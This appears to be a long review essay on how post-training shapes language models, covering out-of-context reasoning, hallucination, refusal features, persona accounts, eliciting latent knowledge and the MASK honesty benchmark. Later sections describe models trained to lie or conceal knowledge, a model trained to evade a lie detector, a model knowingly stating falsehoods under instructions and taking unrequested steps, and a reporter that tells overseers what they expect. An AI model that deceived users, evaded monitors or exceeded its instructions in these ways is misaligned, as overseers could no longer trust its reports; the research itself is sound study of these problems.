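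The second explanation is that training does something much simpler. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the 12-billion-parameter model Gemma 3 by training a small add-on to a single layer. In one task, the model learned to always choose the riskier of two options, or always the safer one, without the options being labelled as risky or safe. It could then describe itself as risky or cautious.

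The researchers examined what the add-on contributed to the model's activity at 40 positions, half of them in an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Almost all the contributions lay along one line. The researchers then removed the add-on and trained a single vector, which they added to the layer's output just before the model answered. This worked about as well as the add-on. When they translated a vector for safe choices into words, the results included "cautious" and "lowering".

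A constant direction towards risk or caution is therefore enough to explain that task. A constant direction could also explain much of emergent misalignment, since adding the toxic-persona direction to GPT-4o had about the same effect as fine-tuning on bad advice. But Li, Dai and colleagues found that different datasets don't all add the same direction. The directions from models trained on medical and financial advice were similar, while those from medical advice and insecure code were nearly unrelated. When they removed the insecure-code direction from a model trained on bad medical advice, its rate of misaligned answers rose from 4.5% to 15.3%.

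They also argue against the idea that the model has taken on a general evil character. The fine-tuned models were consistently worse on questions close to the training data, but models prompted to be evil were not. This is evidence against a character that appears equally in every answer, but weaker evidence against one that appears more often when a question resembles the training data. That pattern is roughly what one would expect if the model were using limited evidence to guess who is speaking.

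For the unnamed cities, Wang, Engels and colleagues also found that one vector was enough, but they added it only at the codename. The vector made "City 50337" work like "Paris" in later layers, rather than shifting all outputs towards Paris. The model could then use what it already knew about Paris to answer questions about the city's country or food.

This suggests how a model could identify the city without working through any geometry. If the network already uses one representation of Paris to estimate distances, moving the codename towards that representation reduces the error on every training example, so gradient descent will move it there. The model then answers questions about food correctly because those answers rely on the same representation. On this account, the result is evidence that the network had a shared model of geography before fine-tuning, and the "reasoning" took place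 in the training procedure.

Some of their findings don't fit neatly. Repeated training runs produced quite different vectors for the same function. The learned vectors also didn't match the obvious candidate, the difference between the activity at a real name and at its codename. When they fine-tuned all layers, as developers often do, the model failed to identify the cities and functions. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so it's unclear whether Treutlein and colleagues' models used the same mechanism.

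An added direction explains other results less well. When Treutlein and colleagues mixed two functions without naming either, there was no codename at which to add the direction, but models still did somewhat better than the baseline. Berglund and colleagues' seven chatbots each had a different task, so no single direction could produce all the behaviors, although a separate direction for each name might.

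In another of Berglund and colleagues' experiments, two invented news sources gave conflicting descriptions of 60 chatbots. For 40 of them, the training data showed which description was right. When one source had been right 75% of the time, the model recalled that source's description for 92% of the remaining chatbots. An inference about which source to trust explains this well, whereas a constant direction can't easily explain it because the correct description was different for every chatbot. However, the model only had to recall the descriptions, not act on them.

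The implanted facts also seem to require something closer to an inference about the world. A general direction might make a model talk more about hot ovens, but it wouldn't obviously raise the model's estimate of a bakery's maintenance costs. The fragile belief about gravity is also consistent with inference, since a reader of 40,000 documents about an inverse-cube law would have to weigh them against everything else written about physics. But the belief could equally be fragile because the older associations were stronger and some prompts brought them out.

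The bird names fit both explanations, because a direction for "nineteenth century" and an inferred nineteenth-century speaker would have many of the same effects. Researchers could compare the explanations by training a single vector on the bird names, as Wang, Engels and colleagues did for risky choices, and then asking the model about things a nineteenth-century speaker couldn't know. If the vector changed only the model's style, but full fine-tuning also stopped the model from mentioning later inventions, one direction would not be enough to explain the effects of fine-tuning.

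## What training to answer requests adds

When researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the bare text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", the model continued with "Pickleball". When they asked the same model in a chat which sport Michael Batkin plays, it apologised and replied that it had no definitive record of a sports figure with that name. In ordinary documents a sport usually follows those words, so a predictor guesses one even when it doesn't recognise the name, whereas the apology comes from post-training.

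A model trained only to predict text may not answer a bare question. Goldberg (2023) notes in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* that it might instead remark that the question is important. Post-training makes answering the normal response, usually with two methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce sample answers written by people or by other models. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, and a scoring method rewards the better ones.

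### A graph of facts and a function that reads it

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave an influential account of what these methods teach in a 2023 talk at Berkeley. As The Decoder reported it, Schulman treats the weights as holding a kind of knowledge graph, a web of linked facts that the model acquired in pretraining. In his account, fine-tuning teaches a function that operates on this graph and puts what it finds into words. Suppose a training example asks for the genre of *Star Wars* and gives the answer "sci-fi". If the graph already links the film to the genre, the example only teaches the model to output a fact it already has.

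Suppose another example asks for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo, and the graph doesn't contain the film. Training still makes the correct answer, "Solo", more probable. Goldberg, who restates Schulman's argument, considers two possible results. The model may memorise this one answer, which does no harm but doesn't help with other questions. Or it may learn more generally to produce a plausible title when the graph supplies none, in which case a true answer has trained it to make things up. The example also penalises any probability that the model gave to "I don't know".

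The same example would be good training for a model that had learned about the film. People who write training examples can't see what is in the model's weights, so they can't easily avoid the problem. Schulman expected it to be worse when a small model learns from a larger model's answers, because the larger one has learned more facts. He proposed using sample answers to teach phrases that express uncertainty, and reinforcement learning to teach when to use them. This relies on models being able to estimate whether they have learned an answer, which he thought they could do for simple questions.

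Readers of Goldberg's essay raised two good objections. One is that fine-tuning that adjusts all the weights could add the missing film to the graph, as pretraining would have done. The other is that in OpenAI's own data from 2022, models invented less after supervised fine-tuning than before it. Fine-tuning could teach guessing in the way Schulman describes, but whether it does depends on how models learn facts that are new to them.

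### Fine-tuning on facts the network lacks

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested this on Google's PaLM 2. They asked the pretrained model each question 170 times, with varying sample questions in the prompt, and called a fact unknown if the model never answered correctly. Then they fine-tuned copies of the model on equally large question sets with different shares of unknown facts. The test questions were about other facts, so the model had to rely on what it had learned in pretraining.

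The model learned the unknown examples much more slowly. After 5 to 10 passes through the data, when performance on separate questions peaked, it had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones. Removing the unknown examples made almost no difference at that point. After 50 passes it had learned everything, and then the unknown examples did real damage. A simple formula fits the test accuracy, in per cent, across the runs:

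$$\text{accuracy} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,K - 8.3\,U,$$

where $K$ and $U$ are the known and unknown examples the model has learned so far, each as a share of the whole set. With a set that is half known and half unknown, learning all the known examples adds about 3.7 points and learning all the unknown ones takes away about 4.2.

Fine-tuning also reduced accuracy on questions that the pretrained model had reliably answered correctly. A copy fine-tuned only on unknown facts still got 95.6% of them right at its best point, but only 55.8% after 50 passes. Accuracy fell on other kinds of question too. For example, learning where unfamiliar places are can make a model worse at naming the founders of organisations.

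These results fit Schulman's prediction, but they don't show that the model had learned to guess. Heavy training on new facts might instead have overwritten old ones or made the new answers appear where they don't belong. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites evidence for the second possibility, in which newly learned answers became more probable even in irrelevant contexts. "Unknown" is also imprecise, since some of these facts may have been in the weights even though the questions didn't retrieve them, like the "lost keys" in Calderon and colleagues' study.

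A better test keeps the questions fixed and changes only the answers that the model learns to give. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, did this with the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. They propose that when a model can't work out the answers to unfamiliar training questions, it can still reduce its error by learning which answers such questions tend to have. The best it can do without using the content of the question is a fixed distribution of answers,

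$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{unfamiliar}} L(P, s_i),$$

where $s_i$ is the sample answer or reward for example $i$ and $L$ is the training loss. On new unfamiliar questions, the model should fall back on this "blind guess".

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned a model on multiple-choice questions. The right answers to familiar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D, while the right answers to unfamiliar questions were always B or C. The model still favoured the right letter on familiar test questions. As the test questions became less familiar, its predictions approached half B and half C. Another model had unfamiliar training questions with all four letters as answers, and its predictions approached an even spread over the four.

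In an experiment with quiz questions, the researchers replaced the answers to unfamiliar training questions with "I don't know", and the model learned to say this mostly when a new question was unfamiliar. When they instead used "I don't know" as the answer to the same number of randomly chosen questions, the model said it regardless of familiarity. This is strong evidence that a fine-tuned model learns a policy for questions it can't answer, and that it learns this policy from a particular part of its training data. The result also counters the objection that the model merely adds new facts to its graph, at least for facts it struggles to learn.

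Gekhman and colleagues tried the same remedy on a set in which half the facts were unknown. The model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right, compared with 43.0% when it answered everything. As a share of all the questions, wrong answers fell from 57% to about 22%, but right answers also fell, from 43% to about 36%. The model had learned to decline some questions it would have answered correctly.

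### Familiar names and the default refusal

To decline at the right time, a network needs some internal sign that it lacks the facts. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues looked for one in Gemma 2 in *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024). They compared names for which the model got at least two details right with names for which it got everything wrong, and searched for features that were active for only one group. One feature was active for unfamiliar names of every kind they tested. It responded to "Michael Joordan", the film "20 Angry Men" and the Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine", but not to the real names.

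The features came from the pretrained model, before anyone had trained it to decline questions. They are useful for prediction because the text after a famous name is much easier to predict in detail than the text after an obscure one. But they also affected the chat version. Adding the unfamiliar-name direction made the smaller Gemma model decline nearly all of 100 questions about unfamiliar names, and removing the direction from its weights made it decline far fewer. With the familiar-name direction added, the model invented details about a basketball player who doesn't exist. Post-training had apparently connected features the model already had to the new behavior of declining questions.

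The unfamiliar-name direction also reduced later heads' attention to the name. In the three-step account of recall, these heads extract a subject's attributes, so the direction seems to interfere with retrieval as well as prompting a refusal. The edits were about twice the usual size of the whole residual-stream vector at those layers, and their effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model.

The researchers who traced the Dallas prompt used the same method to find a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features that lead to replies such as "I can't answer" are active by default in any chat. When the model recognises a name like Michael Jordan, "known answer" features suppress these default features, and the model answers "basketball". It doesn't recognise the name Michael Batkin, so the default features stay active. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features,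 the model named an apparently random sport for Batkin, sometimes chess.

The mechanism misfires when a model recognises a name but lacks the fact requested. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku gave the title of a famous paper he didn't write. Several "known answer" features were weakly active, presumably because the name was familiar, and they held back the refusal, so the model guessed a paper that would be plausible for someone who works on deep learning. When the researchers suppressed those features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. It declined without this intervention when asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher.

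This explains one kind of invented answer, but the traced features are only part of the mechanism. The interventions had to be very strong, and activating the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make the model refuse the question about Michael Jordan. Familiarity with a name is also only a rough sign that the model has stored a particular fact about the person. A model could easily recognise Karpathy's name without having stored anything about his papers, or it could have stored a fact about Batson but refuse by default to give it.

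### Why scoring rules reward guessing

Even a model with a perfect signal of its own uncertainty would need an incentive to act on that signal. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that common training and testing methods reward guessing instead.

Models' tendency to give false answers starts partly in pretraining. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't infer one it hasn't learned. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" proves, under certain assumptions, that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the data contain no errors. DeepSeek-V3, which had also been through post-training, gave three different wrong dates when asked for the birthday of Adam Kalai, who co-wrote the paper, although the prompt told it to answer only if it knew.

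Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a probability $p$ of being right, guessing earns $p$ points on average and declining earns nothing, so guessing is better however small $p$ is. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks gave no credit for declining. The tenth gave partial credit, but could still score "I don't know" below a fairly good answer that contained made-up information.

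They propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in each question and subtracting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. Guessing is then worthwhile only if

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0, \quad\text{which means}\quad p > t.$$

At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer costs nine points, so a model that is 80% sure should decline.

This argument is about what would maximise a score. Kalai and colleagues don't show that changing a benchmark changes how developers train their models, but Kang and colleagues show what happens when the rewards themselves change. They gave a model two points for a right answer and took away three for a wrong one. As questions became less familiar, the model guessed more often if declining also lost three points, and declined more often if declining lost none. Under the second rule, guessing scores higher on average than declining only when the probability $p$ of being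 right is above 60%, because the expected score for guessing is $2p - 3(1-p)$.

Rewards based on human judgement bring a different problem. Schulman warned that people reward what sounds right to them, and that a system trained to predict which of two answers they prefer doesn't measure how much better one is. A made-up answer that sounds confident can therefore score well if the person judging it can't check it.

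### Selecting abilities or adding them

If a model answers requests mostly by recalling facts it learned in pretraining, it should need only a little post-training. Zhou and colleagues argued for this in 2023 with LIMA, a competitive assistant they made by fine-tuning a pretrained model on only 1,000 good examples. They proposed that a model gains nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it the style or format for dealing with users.

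The slow learning of new facts supports the part of this claim about knowledge. But Gekhman and colleagues also found that fine-tuning affects how well a model uses the facts it has. Some facts were shaky, meaning the pretrained model got them right with some prompts but not others. The model answered 60.1% of shaky test questions correctly after fine-tuning on facts it always got right, and 69.9% after fine-tuning on other shaky facts. The format was the same in both cases, so the model had learned more than format.

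Reinforcement learning can reward only what a model produces, so it tends to select among things the model already does. A model that never answers "I don't know" can't be rewarded for it, which is why Goldberg suggests teaching the phrase with sample answers first. Berglund and colleagues' experiment with film reviews showed the same limit, since the control model never learned to get the bonus for writing in German.

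Even when training only selects among abilities a model already has, it can improve the model's answers a lot. In ten trials by Kalai and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 always counted two or three D's in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. Reasoning models, which learn partly from rewards to work through a problem in writing, count letters correctly. The pretrained networks could probably already spell out a word and count. If so, training added the habit of combining the two, which led to the correct answer. Thinking seems to improve factual recall in a similar way, by helping the model retrieve facts already stored in its weights.

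Post-training can also change which internal representations a request activates. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted during a task and asked to reflect. The model's behaviour also improved when it was not interrupted, although the researchers had never trained that behaviour. Concepts such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in the J-space during the task, and suppressing them largely undid the improvement. The model surely had a concept of honesty already, but training made it active in new situations.

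Some evidence suggests that fine-tuning also adds new structure. In Haiku, features for particular dangers respond mostly to ordinary documents, while a broader "harmful request" feature responds mainly in chats and leads to refusals. Feature sets that the researchers built from pretraining data alone contained very few refusal features. They suspect that the model learned about the separate dangers in pretraining and that fine-tuning joined them into one general category. If so, fine-tuning made a new concept from old ones, which is hard to describe as a change in style.

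### Predicting what a character would say

Schulman's account leaves out who is speaking. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that to predict a story or a forum thread, a network has to model what the people in it believe and want. Pretraining therefore teaches the network to simulate many characters, and post-training refines one of them, the Assistant. When a user asks a question, the network predicts what the Assistant would say. Marks and colleagues cite earlier proposals of this idea, including those by the pseudonymous writer janus (2022) and Shanahan and colleagues (2023).

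A pretrained network can play the part of an assistant without further training. In 2021, researchers got one to act as a rudimentary assistant by starting its prompt with fourteen sample conversations. Some odd behaviour of finished assistants also makes more sense if they are playing a character based on people. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". A Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. The model had not learned in training that it owned a blazer, but a human shopkeeper might well wear one.

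The two accounts predict different answers to a question such as "How many states are there in the United States?" The weights of any large model must link the country strongly to the number 50, so if post-training had taught only a function that reads out the best-supported fact, the model would answer 50. But the model that Betley and colleagues fine-tuned on outdated bird names, which began to answer as if it were living in the nineteenth century, could answer 38. That was the correct number from 1876 to 1889, so it is the answer a speaker from those years would give.

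In the character account, training on the bird names affects an answer about states because someone who uses those names probably lived when there were 38 states. The graph account can describe the same result if we suppose that the training taught the function to read out old facts, but it doesn't explain why bird names would affect an answer about states. Both accounts need stored facts, since the network can't produce 38 without having learned some history. They differ on what determines which fact it produces. One could test this by asking the same model to answer as a geographer in 2026. If it said 50, the fine-tuning had changed the speaker and left the model's knowledge of the current number intact.

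A character can also know things that aren't stored in the network. An expert on AI could name a paper by Karpathy, so a network playing that expert may produce a title even if it has none stored, much as a novelist writes plausible chemistry for a brilliant chemist. When a person in a document writes "I don't know", the words reflect what that person doesn't know, regardless of what the network has stored. An honest assistant is therefore an unusual character to learn, because what it admits to not knowing has to match what is missing from the weights. The familiar-name features could supply that match, which would make them part of the character as well as part of Schulman's reading function.

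Marks and colleagues also use the relation between author and character to explain mistakes. If a character in a story says that water boils at 50°C, the author may have intended the error or may not know any better. Marks and colleagues attribute most strange mistakes by assistants, such as miscounting the r's in "strawberry", to the limits of the network that plays the Assistant. This is plausible, but it makes their account hard to refute, because human-like behaviour counts as evidence for the character and behaviour unlike any person's can be explained as the network playing the character badly. In one example, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out in its thinking that 3 + 5 = 8 is correct, told the user that it was incorrect, and then corrected itself. They suggested that the network was trying to combine two conflicting beliefs about the Assistant. They are unsure how much of an assistant's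 behaviour their account explains.

Post-training apparently instills the Assistant character deeply enough that the model reads the user's message from the Assistant's point of view. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares a finished assistant with the pretrained network it came from. In the finished assistant, reactions such as empathy or concern about safety appear in the J-space while the model is still reading the user's message. Predicting the document would not particularly require the Assistant's reactions at that point, because the text is still the user's.

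The finished model also seems to treat other characters differently from the Assistant. When it plays someone other than Claude, the J-space marks its replies as fictional, and when researchers begin its reply with words that go against its preferences, "BUT" appears in the J-space. If the network treated all characters alike, we would not expect it to mark some of them as fiction. This fits a version of the character account in which post-training makes one character the default and changes how the network processes everything it reads in a chat. It fits less well with the idea that the network selects a speaker only when it starts to reply.

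## Whether the answer reports what the network represents

Post-training can reward answers that only sound right, so a network could represent a fact correctly and still learn to give the answer its judges expect. The last of the six claims, that an answer reports what the network represents, would then be false in the cases where people are least likely to notice.

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) posed the research problem of how developers could train a model to report what it knows even when nobody can check the report.

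### The diamond in the vault

Their example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The core of the system is a predictor that takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge the predicted footage, and the system carries out actions that lead to footage they like.

Some actions, such as tampering with the camera or replacing the diamond with a fake, would lead to a bad outcome but produce footage that looks fine to the people watching. The predictor could hardly get this footage right without representing the tampering somewhere, because the tampering produces the footage.

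Christiano and colleagues therefore consider adding a reporter, a second output that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions about it. Developers would train the reporter on cases simple enough that people can be sure of the right answer, and hope it also answers truthfully in harder ones.

At least two different reporters would pass this training. The "direct translator" puts what the predictor represents into human terms. For example, if the predictor tracks what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond's coordinates and checks whether they are inside the vault. The "human simulator" uses only the actions and the footage to work out what a person who saw them would believe. The table shows how each would answer the question "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

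| What happened | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond stayed where it was | Yes | Yes |
| A thief took it in full view of the camera | No | No |
| A thief replaced it with a perfect fake | No | Yes |

They disagree only in the last row, where the person is mistaken. The training data should contain no such cases, since people can't label them correctly. If a few get in with the wrong label, the human simulator fits the data better, because it reproduces the mistake.

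### Which reporter training would favour

Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that works whatever form the predictor's internal model takes, so they rejected a proposal once they could describe one plausible case where it fails. Their counterexamples don't show how often a method would fail.

The translator seems simpler than the human simulator, which is one reason to expect it. The human simulator has to contain a person's whole model of the world, while the translator only has to locate a few concepts in the predictor. But the length of the translation depends on how the predictor represents the world. If it represents the vault as atoms or fields, finding "diamond" among them could take a longer program than simulating a person, whose model of the world stays the same size regardless of the predictor.

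The translator might also be faster, since the predictor has already computed where the diamond is and the translator only has to look it up. But with a large enough predictor, such as one with $10^{13}$ internal variables, even looking up an answer could take more computation than simulating a person's reasoning about some footage. Christiano and colleagues were less sure of this counterexample, because some questions may be hard enough that reusing the predictor's computation always saves time.

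Another proposal is for developers to favour reporters that draw only on the steps of the predictor's computation that come before the predicted footage, which is produced last. In the counterexample, a thief rigs the camera and then steals the diamond only if nobody will find out. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but whether the thief will take it is still undecided. A reporter under pressure to use earlier steps could therefore learn to report what people will believe instead of what happens to the diamond.

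Better training data would help up to a point. A person who operates the vault and plans a trick can label the case correctly, even if an observer would miss the trick. But a reporter could fit those labels by simulating an observer who checks for every trick a person could think of. That reporter would still miss tampering that relied on physics no person understands.

Christiano and colleagues did not conclude that the problem is hopeless, and Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at about 50%. Their counterexamples mostly require a predictor whose concepts are very unlike ours. Current language models may be easier to translate; simple linear probes, for example, can find places and dates in their internal activity. But pretraining also makes the human simulator easy to learn, because the network already represents what people would write. A preference for simple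 or fast computation therefore does not clearly favour the translator.

### Looking for truth without labels

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method that tries to avoid human judgement altogether. It uses the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

It starts with pairs of texts, such as "Is Kilimanjaro in Tanzania? Yes" and the same question followed by "No". The researchers record the network's activity for each text. They subtract the average for all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" vector, and do the same for the "No" texts, so that the last word alone doesn't separate the two groups. A linear probe then converts the vectors into $p^+$ and $p^-$, the probabilities that the "Yes" text and the "No" text are true. Training adjusts the probe to minimise the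 average over all pairs of

$$\big[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2.$$

The first term of the loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe that always answered 0.5 would make this term zero, so the second term penalises probabilities near 0.5. Two probabilities of 0.5 give a loss of 0.25, while 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.01. The method never uses the right answers, although the researchers used them afterwards to decide which end of the probe's scale meant "true".

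Averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, CCS was right 71.2% of the time and the models' own answers were right 67.2% of the time. A probe trained with the right answers reached 83.7%. When the researchers put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS still got 83.8% right using the same model's activity. The prefix didn't mislead most of the other models, so the result is promising but limited to one model.

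The formula has no term for truth, and this is a weakness. Any property that belongs to exactly one text in each pair gives an equally low loss. "What a human judge would believe" is such a property, so the human simulator would pass the consistency test as easily as the translator. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes a related practical problem. Subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the texts, but the next most prominent one may not reflect knowledge either.

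### Truth and what goes along with it

The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann made this objection in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023) and extended it to probes trained on labelled statements. True statements tend to share other properties, such as being widely believed, and a probe could detect one of those properties instead of truth. They also found that probes trained on plain statements did badly on negated ones, which a probe for truth should also classify correctly.

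Later work answers part of the objection. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, found evidence that sufficiently large language models represent the truth of simple statements along a line. Their probe takes as its direction the difference between the average activity for true statements and the average for false ones. Edits to the activity gave causal evidence that later layers use this direction. But if the statements used to find it were both true and widely believed, an edit can't show which of the two the direction represents.

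Another approach is to train models to give false answers in some contexts. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned models with up to 12 billion parameters to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob". In the addition task, for example, the models were trained to accept a sum in Bob's case only if its first digit was one too high.

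The researchers trained probes only on prompts with Alice, where the right answer and the model's output are the same, so a probe could learn to read either. They then tested the probes on prompts with Bob. On a scale where 0% means following Bob's errors and 100% means reading the truth as well as in Alice's prompts, the best method scored 89%. It scored 75% when the researchers trained it on Alice's easy questions and tested it on Bob's hard ones.

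The probes worked best in the middle layers and became less predictable in later layers, so these networks seem to work out the right answer even when they are about to give a different one. CCS was weaker, scoring 54% in the harder test and only 15% when trained on Alice's and Bob's prompts together. A detector that flagged unusual activity, without reading the answer, was very good at telling Bob's prompts from Alice's.

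This is good evidence that truth probes do more than predict what the model will say, but they may still track what a well-informed person would believe rather than what is true. Mallen and colleagues needed questions with known answers to score the probes, and a well-informed person would get those questions right too. Every experiment of this kind has the same limit, because researchers can't grade a probe on facts nobody has established.

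### Larger models and trained liars

More recent studies test whether such methods still work on larger models and different kinds of lies. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) compared four lie detectors on 31 open models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters. Two were probes, one used the probabilities of the model's outputs, and one was a judge that read the model's chain of thought. When prompts led the models to lie, all four detectors did better on more capable models.

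Cooney then tried them on 13 reasoning models trained to say the opposite of what they believed. The probes and the probability-based detector did much worse. The judge still reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, where guessing would give 0.5, but this was partly because the researchers had used chains of thought to verify what the models believed. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about a model's beliefs.

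Size alone evidently doesn't make a probe transfer from one kind of lie to another. Perhaps probes trained on prompted lies partly detect the prompt's pressure to lie, which would be missing when a model lies because of its training. A model can also learn to defeat a particular probe. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) reports training a model that evaded the researchers' own method of reading its knowledge, and recommends using the method only alongside other checks.

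Methods that use only a model's text sometimes recover what it leaves out better than probes do. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a piece of knowledge while denying that they had it. One model wrote replies that suited a female user but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. The most effective techniques for revealing this knowledge supplied the first words of the model's reply and let the model continue, which required no access to its internal activity.

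In the same group's *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), the secret was a word that the model hinted at but never stated. The word wasn't in the training data or the prompt, so the model must have inferred it from the hints it had learned to give. Both questioning the model and reading its activity revealed the word.

### Four reasons for a mismatch

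When asked which currency is used around Kilimanjaro, a model whose weights link the mountain to the Tanzanian shilling might still answer "the Kenyan shilling", either because recall failed or because it agreed with a user's suggestion. Rewording the question should help if recall failed, and removing the suggestion should help if the model was agreeing with the user.

The model may also be playing a character who would get the currency wrong, such as a confused tourist in a story. Asking the same question outside the story should then produce the right answer. Finally, the model may misstate the currency knowingly, representing the answer as false while presenting it to someone as true. The right answer should return when the model no longer has a reason to mislead.

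These reasons can overlap. A model can agree with a user while representing the user as wrong, and it can play a character who lies. Definitions of lying in this research often separate only some of these reasons. In the data used by *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), a reply counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer about something it otherwise gets right. This definition rules out wrong answers caused by missing knowledge, but not those caused by role-play.

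### Belief and statement in MASK

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, presents a test that separates failed recall from the other three reasons. Each of the test's 1,500 examples is about a checkable fact, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%.

The researchers first ask the model about the fact three times in neutral terms. For yes-or-no facts, they add two indirect questions. If the answers agree, they count as the model's belief, $B$. A separate prompt puts pressure on the model to make a false claim, for example in a press statement, and its response gives the statement, $S$. Another language model extracts both from the text. With $T$ for the true answer, the scoring is:

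- the model is inaccurate if $B \neq T$;
- it lies if $S \neq B$.

When a model gives a false poverty rate because it can't recall the right one, it usually has a wrong belief or none, so its answer isn't a lie. But if it gives the right rate when asked neutrally and a false one in a press statement, it evidently could recall the right rate.

In results from March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 26.6% of examples and Grok 2 in 63%. Models trained with more computation had more accurate beliefs (rank correlation of 0.87) but tended to be less honest (−0.60). Lack of knowledge therefore can't explain why these models made so many false statements.

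Scores have since risen a great deal. On Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, which uses 500 unpublished examples, the best models avoid lying roughly 96% of the time. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's own tests, gives 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview and 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6. Models have improved unevenly. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, which ran the public test on seven newer models, reports that two were much more honest than the old trend predicted, while most of the others still followed it.

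Evasive responses and unstable beliefs count as not lying, so a model can score high without usually stating its belief. According to Scale Labs, these cases make up roughly 25% to 35% of responses. In the original results, no model stated its belief under pressure in more than 46% of examples.

MASK is less useful for telling agreement, role-play and knowing misstatement apart. Its prompts often apply pressure by assigning the model a role, and MASK builds the intent to mislead into its examples instead of testing for it. MASK did ask GPT-4o afterwards, outside its role, whether its response had been true, and the model's replies matched the benchmark's labels 83.6% of the time. But a model can recognise a statement as false on rereading it without having represented it as false while writing it.

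The chain of thought a model writes before answering provides evidence about whether the answer reports what the network represents. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model was less honest on MASK than other recent Claude models. When a system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) called for it, the model would write that the moon landing was faked or that aliens built the pyramids. In its reasoning, the model recognised that the claim was false, but went along with it because of the instructions and because the response seemed to do little harm. Failed recall therefore can't explain these answers. They look like knowing misstatements, although the model may have treated some of them as part of a role it had been given.

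Even with this evidence, MASK compares one output with another, so a model that always gave the answer a human judge would expect, under pressure or not, would count as perfectly honest. In the vault example, that model would always say the diamond was safe.

### Descriptions of internal activity

Comparing an answer with the network's internal state requires a way to read that state. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used a system that describes the activity at one token in ordinary language. In some transcripts, the model had made something up, and the description indicated that the model represented the material as fabricated. In others, the model left out a caveat that it represented as important. MASK wouldn't detect this omission because it counts only false statements.

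One pattern doesn't fit any of the four reasons. The model took a consequential step the user hadn't asked for, and the description indicated that the model represented the user as having approved it. If the model then said the user had approved the step, the statement would be false but would match the model's internal state. Correcting such an error means changing what the network represents, and training the model to report more honestly wouldn't help.

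Most of these examples came from transcripts of an early version of the model, which Anthropic's monitoring had already flagged, so they show that such mismatches occur but not how often. The problem of the two reporters also applies to these descriptions. A system trained to describe activity could translate it, or it could produce whatever explanation would seem plausible for the text. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona inside the model, rather than an external decoder, to do the reporting, but that persona could also learn to report what its trainers expect. As with a probe, researchers can test a description by editing the activity it describes.
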